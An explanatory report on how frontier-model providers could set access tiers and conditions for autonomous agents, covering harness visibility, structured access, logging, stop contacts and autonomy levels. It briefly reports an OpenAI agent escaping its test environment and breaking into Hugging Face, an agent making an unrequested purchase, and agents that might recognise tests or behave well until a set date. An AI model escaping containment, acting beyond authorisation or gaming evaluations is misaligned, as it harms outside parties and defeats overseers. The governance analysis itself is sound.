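# Tiered API access and conditions for autonomous agent use of frontier AI models

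## How agents reach frontier models, and what an access tier is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that run them and sell access to them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called providers. A provider usually keeps the model on servers and lets customers send it requests. People send requests through an app, and software sends them through an application programming interface (API), for which the provider usually charges by the amount of text processed. Both routes have conditions on who may open an account, how much they may use, what they may use the model for and what records the provider keeps.

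Many requests to frontier models now come from agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with a person approving some, few or none of them. On GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, the share of projects with coding agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, according to Anthropic. The deployer is the person or firm that starts an agent and answers to the provider for it. Autonomous use means letting the agent run for many steps without a person approving each one. An access tier is a level of access with its own entry requirements, permissions, limits and duties. Whether autonomous use should have its own tier depends a good deal on what the provider can see of that use.

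### One overnight task

Suppose a developer goes home and leaves an agent to find out why an export function drops the last row of a table, fix it and run the tests. The model runs on the provider's servers. The developer's laptop holds the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, supplies its tools and stores its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stage by stage.

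Before the first request, the harness adds several things to the developer's sentence, including general instructions, a list of tools and their inputs, the folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, and the current folder. It sends all of this to the provider in one request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as print a file. The harness carries out the call on the laptop and sends a new request containing everything so far plus the output. The loop runs until the model returns a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

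| Stage | What reaches the provider | What only the deployer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and first request | The task, the account, the list of tools, the permission settings as the harness reports them | The rest of the laptop, and whether anyone is watching |
| Model's reply | The whole reply, with any tool call | Whether a person approves the call |
| Tool runs on the laptop | Nothing | The code behind the tool and its effects on files, accounts and other people's systems |
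| Next request | The result, in the form the harness returns it | Whatever the harness left out or changed |
| Final message | The model's own account of the work | Whether the repair holds, and whether anyone reviews it before it goes live |

The third row depends on where the tool runs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that the customer writes and runs. Anthropic receives the tool's description and its result, but never its code. A tool named "run tests" could also publish the program, and the request would look the same. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and a code-execution service itself, so it knows what ran in those cases.

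By morning the provider may have received several hundred requests, which are hard to link into a single record of the agent's work. Each request repeats the history, so a late one contains much of the night's work. But Codex replaces the history with a shorter one when it passes a set length. Codex also doesn't use an API feature that would link each request to the previous one, partly to support customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs the provider doesn't store. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Its researchers had to study tool calls one at a time and could not tell whether the financial trades the model ordered took place.

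They didn't have this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where they could follow a piece of work from start to finish. A later Anthropic study used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. OpenAI also offers a hosted service that records an agent's turns, tool calls and subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). So a provider that also runs the harness can check conditions on a whole session, while one that only answers API requests has to infer the session from individual requests.

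### Routes and parties

A deployer can get access directly from the provider, either by paying for a subscription and signing in to the provider's own app or by using an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to be charged. Other routes go through a third company. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists cloud platforms, aggregators that resell hundreds of models behind one API, and gateways and relays that pass requests on. Some agents need no frontier provider because they use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most agents let the user change route by editing one setting, so a strict condition on one route does little if the same model is available on easier terms through another.

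Cloud platforms differ in who processes customers' prompts and outputs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Anthropic's Claude models in two ways. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes one in which AWS handles sign-in and billing while Anthropic operates the service and processes the data. AWS tells customers who use this service that Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy bind them. The other is Amazon Bedrock, where AWS processes the data inside its own systems. Microsoft's platform, Foundry, has a similar split. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic runs the Claude models there and processes the data even when the models run on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Foundry and monitors their use for abuse, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts or outputs.

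These arrangements can change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers who wanted the model had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. AWS has since dropped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it, because the provider makes human review a condition of access, but Anthropic does not receive the text. Anthropic can therefore require that Bedrock customers accept human review, but it cannot do the review itself.

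An intermediary, which passes other people's requests to a provider's models, adds another set of rules. OpenRouter, a large intermediary, says the providers it uses have retention policies separate from its own. By default, OpenRouter does not log prompts, but it screens requests for child sexual abuse material and sorts a small sample of prompts into categories. It uses the Claude Platform on AWS, so an overnight repair job could involve the developer, OpenRouter, AWS and Anthropic. In that case, Anthropic's customer would be OpenRouter, not the developer.

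### Why many unsupervised steps differ from one answer

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window has no effect until someone acts on it. Canale and Soulis stress that agents on a laptop act with the user's full privileges. A mistake also carries into later steps, because the result of each step goes into the next request. If every step had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps would be free of error only about 37% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for work like the export repair, where the agent can try again when a test fails. It is more realistic where nothing signals the mistake, as when an agent sends messages to strangers.

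Strangers are also the least able to do anything about it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Another agent checks prices so often that it overwhelms someone else's service. The people affected see the messages or the traffic but can't tell which account is behind them. The provider has the account and the logs, but no efficient way to find the right session among its many customers.

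In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own evaluation. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were linked. Chocron and colleagues accept that human attackers are just as hard to trace. They argue that agents are a more urgent problem because one deployer can run many at once, a single task can start several more, and incidents pile up faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

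Anthropic's best figures on how much agent use is unsupervised come from a sample of 998,481 tool calls on its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls. That figure is an upper bound, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks, at 67% of calls for the most complex and 87% for the simplest. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but in a sample this large that is about 8,000 actions.

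In the Claude Code data, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. They were approving fewer individual steps and watching for trouble instead. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a tier that treated every unapproved step as unsupervised would misclassify many of the most attentive deployers.

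### Structured access

The idea that a provider should shape what people can do with a model, rather than either publish it or keep it secret, is older than the current agents. Shevlane (2022) named this approach and developed a theory of it in *Structured Access*. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. It aims to prevent harmful use, intended or not, and to prevent the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the system.

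The second aim exists because a model is both a tool and a piece of information. A developer who publishes the model's parameters hands over both. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't withdraw it. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, since people can use the model without getting the information they would need to rebuild it.

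A developer can build controls on use into the software or into the procedure for getting access. A developer who does not want a model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Controls on copying include a cap on queries, which makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's outputs. Shevlane argues that these controls work best when the model stays in the cloud, where the developer can watch how people use it, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The chapter already mentions tiered access for different types of users.

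One objection is that the scheme concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that open release lets each user use a model freely but gives them no say over how others use it. The point about open release is fair, but the reply answers the objection only where an outside body has set the rules.

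One of Shevlane's examples is a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, where the whole interaction passes through the provider's interface. Most of an agent's tools, however, lie outside that interface. The provider can still refuse, slow or cut off the model's replies, and the agent stops without them. But unless the provider also runs the harness, it must largely trust the deployer to meet conditions at the deployer's end, such as having a person approve anything before it goes live.

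### The four parts of a tier

An access tier has four parts: what triggers it, who is admitted, what conditions apply and what ends it. Under the Bedrock rule for Claude Fable 5, for example, a request to the model is the trigger. AWS admits any account whose owner has switched on the review setting. The conditions are data retention for up to 30 days and possible human review. If the owner switches the setting back to zero retention, access ends and the next request returns an error.

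The parts of an access tier can vary independently. Providers assign usage tiers, which set how much an account may use, mainly on payment history and ask little about the customer's purpose. For other tiers, a provider could admit anyone and then impose heavy duties, or vet applicants closely and impose few duties afterwards. A trigger based on autonomous use is hard to apply. AWS can read the model's name in a request, but no field in an API request reliably shows that nobody is supervising the agent.

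### Application review at OpenAI

OpenAI tried strict admission and later gave it up. When it opened GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to outside developers, they needed its approval to build applications on the API. Shevlane records that OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it would judge case by case. The rules became detailed. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added requirements for the case-by-case group. In March 2022 it reorganised the rules under the heading "App Review".

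OpenAI dismantled the system within eight months. On 25 October 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies, and described the change as a move to an "outcomes-based approach". On 9 November it dropped registration altogether and would from then on look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. The changelog gives no reason for the change and no figures on how many applications OpenAI had reviewed or refused, so we can't tell from it whether review had prevented much harm. Instead of checking applications beforehand, OpenAI now relied on detecting misuse and then ending access, an approach limited by how much the provider can see of what its customers are doing.

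Prior approval has since returned for some services. From 20 November 2026, companies need it to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to build a model into their own application.

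## Proposals for a separate access tier for autonomous agents

OpenAI's new rule bases approval on who will have direct access to a model and does not consider how closely anyone supervises the software that uses it. Some researchers think supervision should count. A provider could sell a separate kind of access for agents, with its own application and contract. Or it could keep one kind of access and give customers additional duties whenever they run an agent. Much of the debate about access, however, concerns how capable a model is, and rules based on capability would treat an agent and a person at a keyboard alike.

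Hardly anyone has proposed a separate access tier for agents. The closest proposal would put autonomous systems in the top tier of a scheme run by regulators, alongside very capable systems that take no actions of their own. Most work on agents suggests extra duties instead.

### A top tier for autonomous systems

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and contains small models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development. Its users must register, and for more capable models they must also verify their identity and accept monitoring. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems, which nobody may download. Only vetted organisations may use them, through a service that identifies every user, logs their activity and can cut off their access.

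An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. Each rating points to a tier, and the highest one decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

The autonomy scale has five levels. At level 0 a system only answers prompts, and at level 1 it uses tools within a single turn with human confirmation. A level 2 system carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. A level 3 system works for extended periods with authority over external actions, and a level 4 system can acquire resources, start subagents or change its own deployment. Autonomy at level 3 or 4 counts towards placing a system in Tier 3, even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. A system that its developer offers for autonomous operation belongs in Tier 3 in any case.

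This would heavily burden a developer who leaves an agent to repair an export function overnight. The agent works for hours and can edit files, which looks like level 3, and if it starts subagents it reaches level 4. Read literally, the scheme would allow this only within a vetted organisation. Yet the same agent drops to level 2 if the developer stays up to approve its work at checkpoints. Toh and Jain assign tiers to systems, but here the level depends on a setting that the user controls. A regulator would have to rate every combination of model, harness and permissions, or rate each model by the most autonomous use anyone could make of it. The second approach would put almost any model that can use tools in Tier 3.

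The formula also fits poorly with Toh and Jain's reason for including autonomy, which is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a mistake or misuse. The formula takes the highest of the four ratings instead of multiplying them, so a system that rates Tier 2 on all four stays in Tier 2, however badly its risks combine. A weak model can enter Tier 3 on autonomy alone, even though anyone can download a Tier 1 model and run it in a loop.

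Toh and Jain concede that models leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. They expect their scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it. The scheme is untested. Its most useful idea for an agent tier is to require users to accept identification, logging and revocation together, since a log is of little use if nobody knows whose activity it records or can act on it.

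### Extra duties within ordinary access

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that society needs to know where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways of finding out. The company that serves the model is well placed to apply all three, because the model's inputs and outputs pass through its systems.

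An identifier is a mark on an agent's output. In a request to a bank, it could be a header, a short label like those web browsers already send. It might show only that an agent made the request, or it might identify the particular agent and link to an "agent card" listing its goals, tools, permissions, test results and the people responsible for it. If several victims of a scam complained, a regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to a card and ask the company behind the agent to investigate or shut the agent down.

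Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behaviour as it happens. An automated monitor can detect the use of a forbidden tool, a leak of sensitive data or a breach of a usage cap. It can also react when an agent gains a lot of influence, for example by making large transactions or running many subagents. The company could then pause the activity until the user explicitly approves it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Monitoring catches only problems that the monitor can detect immediately, but it doesn't require anyone to store the text, so it is compatible with the zero-retention agreements that some business customers have.

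Logs are meant to help with problems that come to light later. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company over several years, whose bias might show only in the overall pattern of its decisions. Logs could record tool calls, memory use and running time, and a company could use them to limit how long an agent may run. The logs may have to be kept after the agent stops, because a user can start a new one with the same instructions and memory.

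Chan and colleagues suggest that the services agents use could encourage people to adopt these measures. A bank or a laboratory platform that handles pathogens could refuse requests from agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company. Unlike a condition set by the model's provider, this would reach agents that use open-weight models and apply where the action takes place. A bank or broker knows whether a trade went through, which the model's provider often cannot tell.

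An agent can get around the refusal by operating the bank's website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest better detection of disguised agents, or proof of human identity for risky actions, though an agent could present forged or stolen documents. They also worry about the power of certified companies. If useful services accept only those companies' agents, people will have to use them, however much data the companies log. Voluntary standards, free certificates and limiting the requirement to dangerous services would reduce that risk. Another option is for courts to consider compliance when they decide liability, instead of services turning agents away. Chan and colleagues want more research on all these proposals before anyone adopts them.

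OpenAI published its own list of duties in 2023 in the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper describes an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake but buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval, the user could have withheld authority to buy things, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The paper proposes that society agree on what each party should normally do, so that after an accident we can see who fell short.

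OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes seven practices, including testing an agent for its task, requiring approval for risky actions, giving the user a record of what the agent did, and ensuring that someone can always shut it down. OpenAI did not make these practices conditions of access. Shavit and colleagues suggest the practices could inform terms of use for agents, but say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to divide accountability.

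Later work adds ways to prove that an agent meets such conditions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes certificates covering an agent's tools and the level of autonomy its owner has authorised, which a third party could issue, check and revoke. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* similarly proposes that companies renting out computing power verify their customers' identities. This could cover people who run open-weight models on rented machines, whom no model provider supervises.

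### A tier assembled from these parts

These proposals contain enough for a contract. The table applies one to the overnight repair, with invented amounts.

| Condition | What the developer agrees to | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable person | To give a verified name and answer for the agent and its subagents | Damage that nobody can trace to a deployer |
| Declared purpose | To use the agent only to repair and test the export function, with no publishing and no messages to outsiders | Work that drifts into things nobody asked for |
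| Spending and run length | To stop at $50 of model charges or 300 tool calls, and to allow no purchases | Runaway loops, and mistakes that build up unseen |
| Logs | To keep a record of every tool call for 30 days | Incidents that investigators cannot reconstruct |
| Stop contact | To give a telephone number that someone answers all night | Damage that continues after its discovery |
| Incident reports | To report damage outside the project within 72 hours | The same failure at other deployers |
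| Renewal | To apply again after six months or a change of model | Permissions that outlast the reason for them |

A verified name helps only if the provider can find that name when needed. The provider could test this by staging complaints, in which an outsider reports an agent based on the traces it left and staff try to reach the person responsible. If staff do no better than with ordinary accounts, the verification requirement only adds paperwork. Some of the staged accounts should use false identity documents, since Shavit and colleagues expect criminals to fake identities.

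A declared purpose gives the monitor something to compare the agent's behaviour with. To test whether this comparison is useful, reviewers could examine a mix of runs that the monitor did and did not flag as off purpose, without knowing which were which. The flagged runs should contain clearly more harm. A purpose like "software development" would fail this test because it covers nearly everything a coding agent does. A narrow purpose, such as fixing a bug in one module, would cause false alarms whenever the bug turned out to be elsewhere in the program.

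A spending limit has to cover both the model's charges and whatever the agent buys. The provider bills for the model, so it can enforce a $50 cap on those charges itself. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests a softer version, in which the software coordinating several agents requests human review as costs build up. A limit on purchases is harder to enforce because the provider doesn't see the developer's credit card. Limiting the amount may also be the wrong approach. Tech Policy Press' *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* describes how Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer for people, reportedly bought a dozen eggs for $31 without its user requesting the purchase. A $50 cap would have allowed this, but a ban on purchases without approval would have prevented it.

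The limit on run length comes from Shavit and colleagues, who suggest that agents "time out" until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them. A provider could randomly assign similar accounts limits of 100, 300 or 1,000 tool calls, then compare the damage, the number of unfinished tasks and what people do at the pause. If almost everyone presses "continue" within seconds, the pause wastes time and gives no oversight. This is quite likely if pauses are frequent, since *Agent-Native Applications* warns that people review requests less well when they get too many or have too little time.

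Staged incidents would also show whether the logs are good enough. Investigators who did not know what had happened would try to work out the cause, first from the provider's records alone and then with the deployer's records as well. A provider never sees what a tool did on the developer's laptop. If the provider's records rarely suffice, the tier needs logs from the deployer too, and the provider has to trust that nobody has edited them. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's logs can reveal almost as much about its user as watching the user would. They favor matching the amount of logging to the risk of the task, which would be a reason to keep the logs of a small repair only briefly.

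A stop contact matters most when cutting off the model would itself do damage. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting when someone stops it. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that notifies the people already invited. The natural test of a stop contact is an unannounced drill that measures the time from the complaint to the last action by the agent or any of its subagents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. Even a fast stop would not protect against those actions, so requiring approval beforehand is the better condition.

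Incident reports should lead to fewer repeat incidents. A provider can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing the reports with incidents found through its own monitoring or outside complaints. It should expect few reports if deployers normally lose their accounts for reporting an incident. It would also need to show that it acted on the reports, for example by warning other deployers about the same fault.

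Renewal can loosen conditions as well as tighten them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers use an agent's performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The provider would then have to check that agents with looser limits cause no more harm than before. After n similar, independent runs without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 accident-free runs. A single developer is unlikely to have that many, so the provider would probably need to pool results from many deployers, whose agents and tasks may not be similar.

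### Autonomy as the basis for conditions

Applying conditions like these specifically to agents makes sense only if autonomy is a good guide to risk. Many AI rules are based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), IBM researcher Osogami argues that training computation is too limited a measure for agents, which gain much of their reasoning ability from computation while they work. Computation during use would also be hard to measure, because agents can store results for later or share a task between them. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes.

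The proposal assumes that designers have removed actions that are dangerous in themselves, like launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining risk comes from long sequences of individually harmless actions. Given enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, an agent may take T actions on its own. If runs of T actions also prove very low-risk, the limit rises again. Developers or deployers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how long it may run and what evidence supports that limit.

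A limit on the number of actions is attractive because actions are easier to observe than their effects. Nobody can fully describe the state of the internet or a company before an agent starts work, but a harness can count API calls. Osogami admits that the length of a sequence of actions is not a direct measure of risk, and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length. An agent may read 10,000 files harmlessly or do serious damage with one payment. Osogami therefore allows regulators to count only actions with a tangible effect on the outside world. This is sensible, but someone must then judge which actions matter, which makes the limit much less simple.

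Short runs also provide the weakest evidence about the danger that concerns Osogami most, an agent that seeks control over people. The paper notes that such an agent might recognise a test or behave well until a set date, so 99 safe actions would be little evidence that the hundredth will be safe. Short runs are better evidence about ordinary mistakes, which agents don't deliberately delay. Another gap arises when work is split among several agents, because Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together but has no solution for agents that combine their efforts by chance.

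Chan and colleagues focus on autonomy for more practical reasons. An unsupervised agent can act before anyone notices a mistake, and it is less limited by its user's expertise. Neither reason depends on the model's training. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and suggests that third parties certify it. The distinction matters in the overnight repair because the model is equally capable whether the developer approves every edit or goes home, but somebody can catch a mistake before it takes effect only if the developer stays to review the edits.

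Autonomy is the best basis for conditions that make up for the missing supervisor, such as logs, pauses and a way to stop the agent, but it cannot replace the other grounds for conditions. It is a poor basis for deciding what knowledge a model may give out, because a single answer can give a terrorist working instructions for a weapon, and limiting tool calls would not prevent that. Providers deal with this risk by withholding some capabilities or offering them only through verification programmes. The field of use also matters, since an agent that changes hospital records needs more checks than one that sorts holiday photographs.

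A sceptic can object that the law already covers the harm agents do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that many foreseeable harmful uses of AI are already illegal, including identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Cihon's *Chilling autonomy* (2024) argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and computer crime can steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. On this view, fraud is illegal whether or not the culprit used an agent, and a separate tier mainly burdens people who would have behaved well anyway.

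The reply is strong where a person sets out to do harm and the authorities can find them, but weaker where the deployer intended nothing wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. The same act by an agent may not be illegal, because the agent is not itself a defendant and many offences require intent or knowledge that its deployer may have lacked. Existing law also can't be applied until the facts are known. After the Hugging Face break-in, no one could be held responsible until investigators linked it to OpenAI's agent.

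So a separate tier would add little by repeating the ban on fraud. It can add the things existing law relies on when the wrongdoer is a person, which are someone to question, a record of what happened, and a way to stop it. This also answers part of the complaint about burdens, because a provider could leave its list of forbidden acts unchanged and ask agents' deployers only for these three things.

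Proposals still disagree over who should be liable when an agent causes harm. The example tier names the deployer as the responsible party throughout. The European think tank interface instead proposes five levels of autonomy, with liability largely on the user at the lower levels and on developers and other upstream companies when the user has little control. Its model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. A deployer who can choose the tools, set the limits and stop the run has more control than a passenger. That supports naming the deployer in a tier like the example, but not making the deployer pay for a fault in the model that none of those choices could have prevented.

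### What governments require

None of the laws in force described below requires providers to put autonomous agents in a separate tier. They mostly place duties on the companies that develop frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models it classifies as posing systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". An agent's actions could lead to such an incident, but the model's provider would have to report it, not the customer running the agent.

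California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is also in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and protects its models from theft under the EU's code of practice, which companies sign to show how they meet the AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, it said the document also showed how its practices fit the Californian law. Such documents describe what a developer does about its models, and an individual deployer has no code of this kind to sign.

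US federal policy was less settled in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes that month's executive order on advanced AI as focused on voluntary clearance of models before release. At about the same time, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, issued a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, so any provisions it contains on agents are not binding. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi put the draft at 269 pages and reported seeing mostly complaints about people who were concerned about its provisions for overriding state laws.

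In the same week, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked Congress to require severe-risk evaluations, published safety frameworks, yearly outside audits and incident reports from frontier developers. The most capable models would also need a government evaluation before release. The government could recommend changes but not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan observes that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on the agency's capacity to keep up with evaluations.

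The blueprint contains no access tier for agents and no conditions for the customers who run them. The closest it comes is its advice on government purchasing, which recommends that evaluators assess systems as agencies will use them, with their safeguards and controls, instead of the model alone. Such an evaluation could cover a harness, its permissions and its stopping points, but it would apply only to the government's own use, and not to an agent that a private developer runs overnight.

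Khan also warns that reportable incidents can take years to define, which matters for any tier with a reporting duty. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents it covers still had no settled definition. A provider can write its own definition more quickly, but deployers would then have to follow a different one for each provider.

Guidance from Asia deals with agents more directly and is not binding. The Singapore Consensus accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long run, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers would give agents a way to pause and ask, and deployers would choose the form of oversight. If agents delegate work across several organisations, whoever runs the coordinating software should oversee the whole chain. A provider could write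 much of this into contracts, but the document does not make it a condition of model access.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated arrangements for agents and open models that would let authorities detect risks promptly and trace responsibility. A group based mainly at Beijing institutions wrote it with contributors from several other countries, and it does not represent any government's position. The report also assesses how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment, and the same was true of incident reporting. A regulator would have to check both of these areas, among others, if a government required a separate access tier for agents.

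## How a provider could tell autonomous use from other use

A provider with a separate tier for agents needs a rule for who falls into it. It could go by what the customer declares, by the product, tools or client software in use, or by how long the work runs, how many agents work at once and how often a person approves an action. The provider wants to know whether anyone is supervising, which it can observe only indirectly.

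### Five levels of autonomy

Researchers disagree about how to measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists scales based on the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. A scale based on the user's role fits an agent tier best, because the tier's conditions are meant to make up for a missing supervisor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels this way. It illustrates them with an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

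| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan and takes over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks which topics to explore | Gives advice, pauses the agent and requests changes |
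| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything and delivers the report | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

An agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy, so a developer who approves every edit is not a level 4 "approver". The levels describe how the agent is designed, not whether its user is paying attention. An overnight coding agent that stops to ask before risky actions is at level 4 even if its developer is asleep. The user may also be another piece of software, so an agent that consults a coordinating agent at every step could be at a low level with no person involved.

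The essay proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out the evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would then run its own tests. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the developer would have to renew the certificate, with a quicker review for minor changes.

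In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who only approves or refuses, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The test fits poorly with the essay's own argument that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent that fails alone could get a low rating even if its developer built it never to consult anyone. A provider that relied on the rating would then leave an incompetent, unsupervised agent out of the tier.

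A provider could still ask for a certificate and compare the tools it lists with those in each request, but agents change often. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of active Codex users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that may come with software and connections to other tools, so many certificates would have needed renewal within months.

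### Whether a provider's records reveal the level

Providers don't distinguish autonomous use from other use for most API traffic. To tell level 3 from level 4, a provider would have to know what the agent asked and who answered. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a tool call that needs confirmation goes to a callback, which is a function in the deployer's program. That function can show the call to a person or return "yes" without asking anyone. The provider receives the tool's result in both cases.

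The provider knows more about tools that run on its own servers. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for these tools: the call runs automatically, the session waits for approval, or Anthropic's server evaluates the call. The settings don't apply to tools that customers run themselves. Even when a session waits for approval, the approval could come from another program rather than a person.

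Outsiders can rate a product, but the rating doesn't show how a particular customer uses it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents, including their levels of autonomy, using public information and correspondence with developers. For platforms on which customers build agents, it assesses the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. A provider that did the same would treat every customer as if they had set up that version. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has organisations apply the five levels to agents they build themselves. These organisations know who supervises each agent, but the provider would have to trust what they report.

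### Triggers known before the work starts

The simplest way for a provider to identify autonomous use is to have customers declare it, by ticking a box or agreeing to a contract clause. A false declaration then gives the provider grounds to act. How many customers tell the truth will depend on the tier's terms. Strict conditions would encourage people to call their agents supervised, while higher usage limits would attract people who don't run agents at all. Declarations work best for a company with one steady workload. An individual developer's use can change from minute to minute, since pressing Shift+Tab in Claude Code switches between permission modes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

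The provider always knows which of its products or endpoints a customer is using, but products no longer divide clearly into chatbots and agents. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in the week before 11 June 2026 used at least one external tool. (A turn runs from the user's prompt until the model stops.) A rule covering only Codex would include many turns that use no external tools and miss a good deal of tool use in ChatGPT. A general-purpose API endpoint is even less informative, because chatbots and agents can send it the same kind of request.

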